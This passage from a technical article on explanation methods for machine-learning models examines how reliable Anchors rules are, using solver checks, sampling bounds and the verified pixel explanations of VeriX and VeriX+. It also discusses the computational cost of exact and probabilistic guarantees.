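A program found the rules by searching the training data, for each column, for short combinations of other columns that fixed its value without exception. The researchers used rules with up to five conditions in total, on 62 versions of 24 datasets. They explained three kinds of model, including decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules where the first rule that applies determines the prediction. The table shows the average percentage of explanations that were strictly sufficient, without and with background knowledge.

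| Explainer | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 24.0 → 73.9 | 13.9 → 73.0 | 6.6 → 70.1 |
| LIME | 6.1 → 31.1 | 38.3 → 60.6 | 8.2 → 47.9 |
| SHAP | 49.5 → 91.7 | 72.9 → 93.8 | 58.9 → 95.0 |

For boosted trees, the share of incorrect anchors fell from about 86% to 27%, so most of the failures in the stricter test depended on combinations of values that never occur in the training data. Background knowledge also shortened the exact explanations. For boosted trees on the adult dataset, the smallest abductive explanation averaged 5.0 features without it and 2.8 with it, so a rule as short as a typical anchor was much more likely to be sufficient.

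SHAP's high scores may partly reflect the length of its explanations. SHAP and LIME score every feature, and Yu and colleagues counted all features that pushed towards the prediction as the explanation. A longer list is more likely to be sufficient. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained features that the solver could remove, so a high score doesn't show that an explanation is concise.

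The new test may also be too lenient, because a combination that is missing from the training data is not necessarily impossible. On average, the program found about 2,000 rules per dataset, and each rule held for just over 99% of records that the researchers had set aside. If 2,000 rules each fail for 0.9% of new records, the average new record breaks 18 of them. The failures probably cluster in a few unusual records, but those describe real people, and the solver ignores any counterexample that resembles them. The check therefore gives the least protection to applicants who differ from everyone in the training data, even though they have the most reason to doubt an anchor.

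The failure rate for realistic inputs therefore probably lies between the two results. Even in the lower result, more than a quarter of anchors have a counterexample that breaks none of the known rules. Marques-Silva considers this too many for uses where trust matters.

Nobody has a comparable list of rules for photographs, and Narodytska and colleagues point out that a logical description of valid images may not exist. A solver that can choose any values for the hidden pixels could fill them with noise or another object, so exact checks of image networks usually limit how far each pixel may change.

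### Features that play no part in the prediction

A rule can also mislead by including irrelevant conditions. In the animal example, none of the seven trees uses hair or teeth, so half of the pit viper's anchor consists of features that the model ignores. Correlations in D are one possible cause. If hairless animals in the samples rarely produce milk, adding "no hair" makes mammals rarer and raises the precision. When the search later adds "no milk", the "no hair" condition is no longer needed, but Anchors does not remove it.

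The table of solver results understates this problem because it counts redundant features only in anchors that were strictly sufficient. On recidivism, only about 22 of the 3,696 anchors were strictly sufficient, and about 15 of those 22 contained a redundant feature.

Anchors can be checked more directly on decision trees. A tree reaches its prediction by following one path of questions, so the features on that path are enough to fix the prediction. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) compared anchors with these paths for up to 500 records from each of seven datasets. They also calculated each anchor's exact precision with all inputs equally likely. This is easy in a tree because one can count the inputs on each path by multiplying the numbers of values that each feature can take, then add the counts for the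 paths that lead to the original prediction.

They ran Anchors twice, once with the original training data and once with uniformly drawn data. The table shows the results of the second run, which is the fairer test because its search used the same kind of distribution as the exact calculation. The last column gives the average length of the shortest rules whose true precision is at least 95%.

| Dataset | Anchor features outside the path | Exact precision of anchors | Anchor length | Shortest rule with 95% precision |
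|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 29.4% | 93.7% | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| Dermatology | 43.2% | 87.2% | 13.1 | 4.1 |
| Chess endgames | 16.6% | 97.3% | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Letter | 47.3% | 66.3% | 13.7 | 8.0 |
| Soybean | 66.0% | 75.0% | 19.2 | 6.4 |
| Spambase | 86.2% | 65.3% | 28.0 | 3.7 |
| Texture | 84.4% | 31.6% | 17.5 | 5.4 |

A feature outside the path can still be relevant. Suppose a tree first tests x1. If x1 = 1, it predicts 1 when x2 = 1, and if x1 = 0, it predicts 1 when x3 = 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the path contains only x1 and x2. But {x2 = 1, x3 = 1} is also strictly sufficient, because the tree then predicts 1 whatever the value of x1, so an anchor could reasonably include x3.

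This excuse does not hold for texture, where the anchors were three times as long as necessary and had a precision of 31.6%. The many features outside the path did not make up for the missing ones on it. The low precision is also a more serious failure than the solver's counterexamples, because the anchors missed the 95% average precision that the method is supposed to provide. Only the chess anchors exceeded 95%, though those for adult came close. Izza and colleagues note that Anchors can generate samples that do not follow the distribution supplied to it, which may account for some of the shortfall.

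With the original training data, precision was lower on five of the seven datasets, including dermatology (32.9%) and soybean (33.6%). These figures are weaker evidence about Anchors, because the search here estimated precision on realistic records, while the exact calculation gave equal weight to every possible record.

In another comparison, *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) checked whether anchors include the features that appear most often in the abductive explanations of the same prediction. Anchors usually included some of these features, but in more than 2,000 cases they included none. The paper treats this as a reason to trust anchors less, which is a sensible warning but doesn't prove that an anchor is wrong. If a model predicts 1 when A is true, when B and C are both true, or when B and D are both true, then an input where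 all four are true has three abductive explanations, and B is the most common feature because it appears in two of them. The anchor {A} omits B but is still the shortest sufficient rule.

For text, the clearest case is "indie", the word that appeared in some anchors although the classifier gave it a weight of zero. Lopardo and colleagues proved that an exhaustive search with exact precisions would never select such a word. Removing an ignored word from an anchor leaves the precision unchanged, so the shorter rule also passes, and the search always selects a shorter passing rule over a longer one.

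The argument no longer holds when the program has to estimate precision. {good} and {good, indie} have the same true precision, but if it is close to the 0.95 threshold, sampling error can put the estimate for the first just below the threshold and the estimate for the second just above. Lopardo and colleagues give a bound on how many samples would keep all the estimates accurate at once. For a 20-word review, keeping every estimate within 0.0125 of the true precision with 95% confidence would take about 56,000 samples for each of roughly a million possible rules. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the official search compares far fewer rules and stops sampling much sooner.

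An anchor can include a word that the classifier ignores and still be true, since the rule holds as often as it would without the word. But the word needlessly narrows the rule and misleads anyone who wants to know what the classifier uses.

Most of the words in text anchors seem to matter. For classifiers that add up word weights, Lopardo and colleagues showed that an idealised version of Anchors picks only words that favour the prediction, starting with the most influential. They then ran the official software on neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, and compared the anchors with the words each network's output was most sensitive to. The average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.76 out of 1, depending on the network and the collection of reviews. When the network's confidence in a review was below 0.85, the average was between 0.52 and 0.88.

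## What would a stronger guarantee require, and what does it cost?

The easiest way to strengthen the case for an anchor is to test it on more inputs, which only requires running the model more times. More tests can show that failures are very rare, but only a proof can show that there are none. A proof needs the model's weights, so the method is no longer model-agnostic. Researchers have produced such proofs for image networks, but each one takes from about half a minute to several hours, and in the main experiments it covers only slight changes to the pixels outside the explanation.

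### What a run without failures shows

As in the overlay test, an anchor that fails on a share r of the draws from D has a chance of (1 − r)^n of getting through n independent draws without a failure. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean run supports a failure rate below r with 95% confidence. Solving for n gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Draws needed, all without failure |
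|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million |

For small rates, n is roughly 3/r. A single failure raises the number of draws required for the 5% rate from 59 to 93.

These numbers hold only if someone chose the anchor before making the draws. Suppose a search compares ten rules that each fail on 5% of draws, and tests each rule on 59 draws. The chance that at least one rule shows no failures is 39%, so the absence of failures is weak evidence for the selected rule. To correct for this, the search can test the selected rule on 59 fresh draws or test every candidate on about 104.

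Sampling cannot prove that an anchor holds for every input it covers when there are too many inputs to try. The digit anchors that Wu, Wu and Barrett tested left an average of 289 pixels free. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, an anchor of that size applies to about 10^696 images. For any shorter list of tested images, another model could give the same answers on the whole list but a different answer on an image outside it, and the tests could not distinguish the two models. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that calculating exact precision for a black box would take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features.

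### Bounds for a black box

Koriche and colleagues do prove something weaker. Their method draws m inputs from D, records the model's answers, and has a constraint solver find the rule with at most k conditions that best imitates the model on this sample. The rule predicts the original class where its conditions hold and the other class everywhere else. Its loss, L(r), is the share of all inputs on which it disagrees with the model. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

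$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\bigl[1-\mathrm{prec}(x)\bigr]\;\le\;\min_{r}L(r)+\gamma\qquad\text{if}\qquad m\ge\frac{2}{\gamma^2}\Bigl[k\ln d+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Bigr]$$

where prec(x) is the precision of the rule found for input x, d is the number of features and γ is a margin of error. With 60 features, rules of up to five conditions, and γ and δ both at 0.05, m is about 19,300. Reducing γ to 0.01 raises it to about 483,000. The number of features matters much less, because it enters only through its logarithm.

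The bound depends on how well the best short rule imitates the model. If no rule with five conditions imitates it well, the right-hand side is large no matter how many samples the user draws.

The guarantee also concerns the average input, as Koriche and colleagues stress. Take a model that predicts 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, with all four combinations equally likely. For the input (1, 1), the rule "x1 = 1" disagrees with the model on a quarter of all inputs. Those inputs all fall in the half that the rule covers, so its precision is only 50%. In general, a rule's failure rate on the inputs it covers can be as high as its loss divided by its coverage. A rule with five conditions on evenly split yes-or-no features covers 1/32 of the inputs, so a loss of 1% still allows a failure rate of 32%.

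Even the average may be too optimistic as stated, because the proof averages over inputs with the rule held fixed, when each input actually gets its own rule. Suppose a model answers "yes" on a tenth of all inputs, scattered with no pattern. The rule "always no" explains each "no" and fails on 10% of inputs. Any short rule for a "yes" fails on about 90% of the inputs it covers. The average failure rate is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, although the best rules with up to five conditions have losses of only 10% to 12.5%.

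The researchers compared the method with Anchors by explaining neural networks on 25 tabular datasets and measuring how often the rules failed on uniformly drawn inputs. With up to five conditions, the solver's rules failed less often than those from Anchors on every dataset, for example on 19% of inputs instead of 44% for census data and 9% instead of 59% for Compas. But their average failure rate was 5% or lower on only three datasets. On most datasets the solver reached its 60-second limit and returned the best rule it had found so far, while Anchors took less than a second. The theorem does not cover those cases because it assumes that the solver finds the best rule. Part of the gap in failure rates may come from the set-up, since some of the Anchors rules explained a different label from the one the model had predicted.

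Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) prove a bound that holds for every single input. Their explanations are weighted sums of at most k yes-or-no features that match the model's output exactly at x. They draw changed inputs so that each additional changed feature makes an input less likely by a factor of e^(−σ). Among inputs that give the sum the same value as x, the model's average error relative to its output at x is then at most

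$$(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$$

times the sum's average error over all inputs. With five features and σ = 0, where all inputs are equally likely, the factor is 32. With σ = 3 it is about 1.3, but each feature then has less than a 5% chance of changing. The factor is the inverse of the chance that none of the k features changes, so it repeats the arithmetic of loss and coverage. The guarantee is tight only for inputs that hardly differ from the original.

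They contrast their bound with a theorem that Blanc, Lange and Tan proved in 2021 for explanations taken from a decision tree that imitates the model. That theorem holds with high probability for an input drawn uniformly at random, so it gives no guarantee for a particular loan applicant.

### How much a precision figure reveals

A user might accept an uncertain guarantee if it at least revealed something about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a formal definition of "revealing something". They start with all the models that the user considers possible and that give the observed prediction. Then they discard every model for which the explanation would be false. The explanation is informative if the remaining set F has a lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can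 fit random labels:

$$R_n(F)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sup_{g\in F}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\Bigr]$$

The x_i are n random inputs, and each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A high value means that for almost any labelling of the inputs, some model in the set reproduces it.

Their result for anchors concerns tabular data. If the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth, an anchor with a precision below 1 is not informative, for any sample size n. A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each of the n inputs, give each box any label, and use the rest of the space to bring the precision to exactly 95%, so that precision does not rule out any labelling of the sample. An anchor with a precision of 1 rules out some labellings, because every input it covers must get the same label. Anchors also become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow.

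Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind give no tangible information about complex models, and they doubt that the methods in their current form could satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act. That conclusion is too strong for anchors because it relies on a definition that lets someone pick the model after seeing the sample, to fit it. A real user has one fixed model and then meets a new input. If the input comes from D and satisfies a rule with 95% precision, the prediction will be the same with 95% probability, however complicated the model is. This is useful to know, though it does not show which inputs are the exceptions.

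### VeriX frees one pixel at a time

To rule out exceptions, a tool has to reason about the network's calculations. VeriX, the tool that Wu and colleagues compared with Anchors on the "keep right" sign, keeps some pixels fixed and proves that the others cannot change the prediction within a set limit. In symbols, it divides the pixels of an image x into an explanation A and a set of free pixels B so that

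$$\forall x':\;\Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in A}x'_i=x_i\Bigr]\wedge\Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in B}|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\Bigr]\rightarrow f(x')=f(x)$$

This formula adds a second bracket to the one for strict sufficiency, which lets each free pixel move by at most ε of its range. Within that limit, the proof covers every combination of values, including fractional values between brightness levels.

VeriX first ranks the pixels by sensitivity, changing each one alone and recording how much the network's confidence in its prediction falls. For traffic signs, it sets the pixel to zero. For digits, it reverses the brightness, since most background pixels are already zero. It then goes through the pixels from least to most sensitive, using a verifier, a program that either proves a statement about a network or finds a counterexample. For each pixel, the verifier checks whether the prediction can change when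 that pixel and all those already freed may each vary by up to ε. If the verifier proves that it can't, VeriX frees the pixel. Otherwise, the pixel joins the explanation and stays fixed in later checks.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an image of nine pixels, visited in order for simplicity:

| Pixel visited | Pixels that may change during the check | Can the prediction change? | Result |
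|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Freed |
| 2 | 1, 2 | No | Freed |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | No | Freed |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | Kept |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Yes | Kept |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | No | Freed |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | No | Freed |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | Yes | Kept |
| 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 | No | Freed |

The explanation is {4, 5, 8}. The check for pixel 9 proves the whole result, because it lets all six free pixels change at once. Each "yes" also comes with an image that the network classifies differently, so the user gets a counterexample for every pixel in the explanation. For a handwritten "1", Wu and colleagues use these images to show which pixels rule out an "8", a "5" or a "2".

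Two theorems describe what the procedure guarantees. The first is soundness, meaning that the explanation satisfies the formula above if the verifier never accepts a false statement. The second is optimality, meaning that if the verifier can also confirm every true statement, removing any pixel from the explanation loses the guarantee. Optimality holds because, when VeriX kept pixel 4, the verifier had found a harmful change to pixels 1 to 4, and that change remains possible when more pixels are freed later.

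An optimal explanation here is one with no removable pixel, which may not be the smallest possible explanation. Suppose a prediction stays the same as long as pixel 1 is unchanged, or pixels 2 and 3 both are. If VeriX visits pixel 1 first, it frees that pixel and must then keep the other two. If it visits pixel 1 last, it frees the other two and keeps only pixel 1. Both explanations are optimal, although the first is twice as long as the second.

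The ranking therefore affects the size of the explanations. On digits, they averaged 180.6 pixels with the sensitivity ranking and 294.2 with a random order. The gap was smaller on traffic signs, where they averaged 357.0 pixels with the sensitivity ranking and 383.5 with a random order.

### What the proof covers

VeriX's explanations for digits were smaller than the anchors, averaging 180.6 pixels against 494.9, but VeriX took 175 seconds per image and Anchors took 13. On signs, VeriX took 854 seconds (about 14 minutes) and Anchors took less than half a minute. Wu and colleagues also gave VeriX a robustness score of 100% on both datasets, while 37% and 15% of anchors passed all 1,000 overlays.

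These scores measure different things. VeriX's 100% holds for changes per pixel of up to 5% of the brightness range on digits and 0.5% on signs, or just under 13 steps and just over one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Nobody would notice a change of one step. An overlay can turn a black pixel white, which is too large a change for VeriX's proof for that image to cover.

Comparing the sizes of the explanations isn't fair either, because VeriX lets free pixels change only a little, while Anchors lets them change completely. Wu and colleagues could have made the comparison fair by running the overlay test on VeriX's explanations, or by using the verifier to check the anchors under VeriX's limits on pixel changes, but they report neither test.

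VeriX can in principle cover new backgrounds. With ε at 100%, a free pixel may take any value, so the proof covers every overlay, but the explanation is longer and the proof is harder. Wu and colleagues show that the free area of one handwritten "0" grows as ε falls from 100% to 5%. At 1% every pixel is free, so the explanation is empty. Neither extreme is much use to a reader, and the method doesn't determine which value in between is right.

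With the small limit on signs, VeriX kept about a third of the 1,024 pixels. For each kept pixel, unless the verifier ran out of time, it found that changing that pixel and others already free by about one brightness step could alter the prediction. The explanation therefore partly shows which areas of the sign the network relies on, but it also reflects how easily tiny, well-chosen changes mislead the network.

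Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on a system that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway, using pictures from a camera on the wing. Because the output is a number, the guarantee is that the estimate moves by no more than a set amount, rather than that the prediction stays the same. The explanations followed the lines on the ground but also included an empty area at the bottom, where the absence of a line is informative. They suggest that, with ε at 5%, modest changes in brightness due to the weather will not compromise taxiing. The proof does not support that, because it requires the pixels in the explanation to stay exactly the same, and a passing cloud darkens those pixels too.

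### How the cost grows

The verifier's step takes the most computation. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each ReLU therefore has two cases, so a network with 20 of them has up to about a million combinations. A verifier can rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. The two networks in the main comparison had only 20 ReLUs each.

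For larger networks, Wu and colleagues used an incomplete verifier, which calculates guaranteed limits on each unit's output without checking each case separately. When its result is inconclusive, VeriX keeps the pixel, so the explanation remains sound but may be larger than necessary. On the small digit network, the incomplete verifier cut the time from 175 to 106 seconds but increased the average explanation size from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels. On the traffic-sign network, it saved no time and added 28 pixels.

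The next table gives average times with ε at 3%. The researchers ran the last two networks on different hardware from their main comparison.

| Network | Verifier | Time per check | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small fully connected | Complete | 0.013 s | 161 s |
| Digits, small convolutional | Complete | 0.48 s | 83 min |
| Signs, small convolutional | Complete | 1.57 s | 3.6 h |
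| Digits, 50,960 ReLUs | Incomplete | 2.31 s | 31 min |
| Signs, 106,416 ReLUs | Incomplete | 8.54 s | 2.4 h |

VeriX works on a network with 106,416 ReLUs, so it is not limited to toy models. But the images are tiny, and VeriX runs one check per pixel. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels as a sign image. At 8.54 seconds per check, one explanation would take about five days, even if the network were no larger.

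### Fewer checks with VeriX+

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, which changes three parts of the procedure to reduce the number of checks and the size of the explanations.

VeriX+ replaces the original pixel ranking, which was based on setting each pixel to zero or reversing it, even though the proof allows only a small change. For each pixel, VeriX+ calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's score when that pixel changes by up to ε. It visits the pixels with the highest bounds first, since it can probably free them.

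VeriX+ also checks pixels in blocks. If the verifier proves that a whole block can change without affecting the prediction, that one check excludes all of the block's pixels from the explanation. If not, VeriX+ splits the block in half and tries again. It keeps the pixels in the same order, so it produces the same explanation as checking them one by one. When nearly every pixel has to stay in the explanation, though, most block checks fail, and the method needs more checks than it would going one by one.

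The third change in VeriX+ is to check the closest rival class first. To free a pixel, the verifier has to show that no other class can overtake the predicted one, and with this order a check that is going to fail usually fails early.

The table compares the original method with a version that includes all three changes, using the first 100 test images of each dataset. It leaves out images on which no change within the limit could alter the prediction. The limit was 5% on digits and 1% on the other two datasets. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

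| Network | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 186.7 | 92.3 | 179.5 | 28.4 |
| Digits, convolutional | 105.7 | 439.2 | 100.8 | 42.0 |
| Signs, fully connected | 529.4 | 614.9 | 333.6 | 149.7 |
| Signs, convolutional | 569.0 | 1,897.6 | 355.8 | 251.0 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 438.0 | 465.8 | 238.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 1,617.0 | 553.5 | 371.1 |

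The new ranking makes the explanations smaller, and most of the time saved comes from checking in blocks. On the convolutional digit network, the average time fell from more than seven minutes to 42 seconds. Another way of splitting the blocks, adapted from the QuickXplain algorithm, gave slightly smaller explanations but took longer.

The explanations for photographs are still very large. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, they cover 54% of the image to guarantee the prediction against changes of two or three brightness steps. An explanation that large does little to show a user whether the network relied on the animal or the grass.

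The size of an explanation can indicate that a prediction is wrong or that the input is unlike the training data. On a fully connected digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the prediction was correct and 399 when it was wrong. The researchers also gave a digit network photographs and traffic signs, which it had never been trained on. A random photograph had a larger explanation than a random digit 93% of the time, and a random sign did 98% of the time. Size separated these images from digits better than the network's confidence did. For spotting wrong predictions, size was about as good as confidence, which takes only one run of the network to obtain.

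These results fit the idea that an explanation's size measures fragility, as does an experiment with adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes. The training reduced the average explanation for correctly classified digits from 177 to 128 pixels. The share of those digits for which no change of up to 5% could alter the prediction rose from 4% to 52%. The explanation for such digits is empty, so a user who wants a non-empty one has to raise ε, which makes the proof harder.

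### Exact precision without sampling

VeriX limits how far the inputs may change. Another way to make rules shorter is to allow some exceptions, as Anchors does, but to count them exactly. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, look for a set of features A that satisfies

$$\frac{\bigl|\{z:\;z_A=x_A,\;f(z)=f(x)\}\bigr|}{\bigl|\{z:\;z_A=x_A\}\bigr|}\;\ge\;\tau$$

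and that contains no smaller set with the same property. The fraction is an anchor's precision when every possible input is equally likely. Since it comes from counting, there is no δ and no risk of an unlucky sample.

In their example of a small decision tree, fixing two features guarantees the prediction. Fixing only one preserves it for 15 of the 16 inputs that share that feature's value, or 93.75%, which meets a threshold of τ = 0.93 but not 0.95.

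Removing features one at a time works for strictly sufficient sets, but here it can stop too early, because a shorter rule can have a higher precision than a longer one. For example, a model might have two features with ten values each and give the same prediction for all 100 combinations except (1, 2) and (2, 1). If the input is (1, 1), fixing both features gives a precision of 100%, and removing either one lowers it to 90%. At τ = 0.95, the procedure therefore stops and returns both, even though the empty rule would have passed with 98%. Izza and colleagues report that this rarely happens in practice.

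The method works well for models whose structure makes counting easy. The one-at-a-time procedure runs in polynomial time for decision trees and several kinds of logical circuit. It takes somewhat longer for naive Bayes classifiers, which add up separate evidence from each feature, but is still practical.

The problem is much harder for neural networks, where finding the shortest set that reaches a given precision is NP^PP-hard. The NP part reflects the search through many candidate sets, and the PP part reflects the counting over a huge number of inputs needed to judge each one. Koriche and colleagues also note that finding the shortest such set is NP-hard even for decision trees. It is also NP-hard to find one that is always within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, for any positive α, where d is the number of features. Returning all d features is already within a factor of d, so no fast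 method can guarantee a much better result in every case.

These results concern the worst case, and the problem may be easier for ordinary models. But they help explain why Anchors offers no guarantee about the length of its rules. An efficient search that always found nearly the shortest anchor would solve problems that most computer scientists consider intractable.

### Proofs about realistic inputs

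A proof that covers every possible input has to deal with images of pure noise, and a proof that covers only tiny changes leaves out most real ones. The obvious compromise is to consider all realistic inputs and no others. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, studied what this costs. They add a detector π, a second model that outputs 1 for inputs it considers realistic. A set of features A is then sufficient if

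$$\forall z:\;\bigl[z_A=x_A\wedge\pi(z)=1\bigr]\rightarrow f(z)=f(x)$$

The detector serves the same purpose as the logical rules that excluded impossible records when the solver checked tabular anchors. Nobody can write such rules for images, so the detector has to be a trained model, probably a large neural network.

The running example is a decision tree that tells small images of "0" from images of "1". Without a detector, an algorithm can find in polynomial time a strictly sufficient set from which no pixel can be removed. With a neural network as the detector, the task becomes NP-hard, even though the tree has not changed. Even for a tree that tests a single pixel, checking whether the other pixels are enough means finding out whether the detector accepts any image in which that pixel has the opposite value, and the difficulty of that depends on the detector.

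Amir and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of explanation types, explaining a model together with its detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector alone. Telling realistic images from unrealistic ones is often harder than the original classification, so the detector is likely to be the larger model. They also show that neural networks and decision trees can efficiently combine both jobs in a single model, which avoids the need for a separate detector, but that linear classifiers cannot unless P = NP.

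The resulting proof would depend on the detector as much as on the classifier. If the detector rejects photographs taken in fog, the proof does not rule out counterexamples among them. A detector that accepts only the original image would make the empty set sufficient for every prediction. If the detector accepts too much, the verifier finds counterexamples made of noise, and the explanation grows to cover most of the picture.
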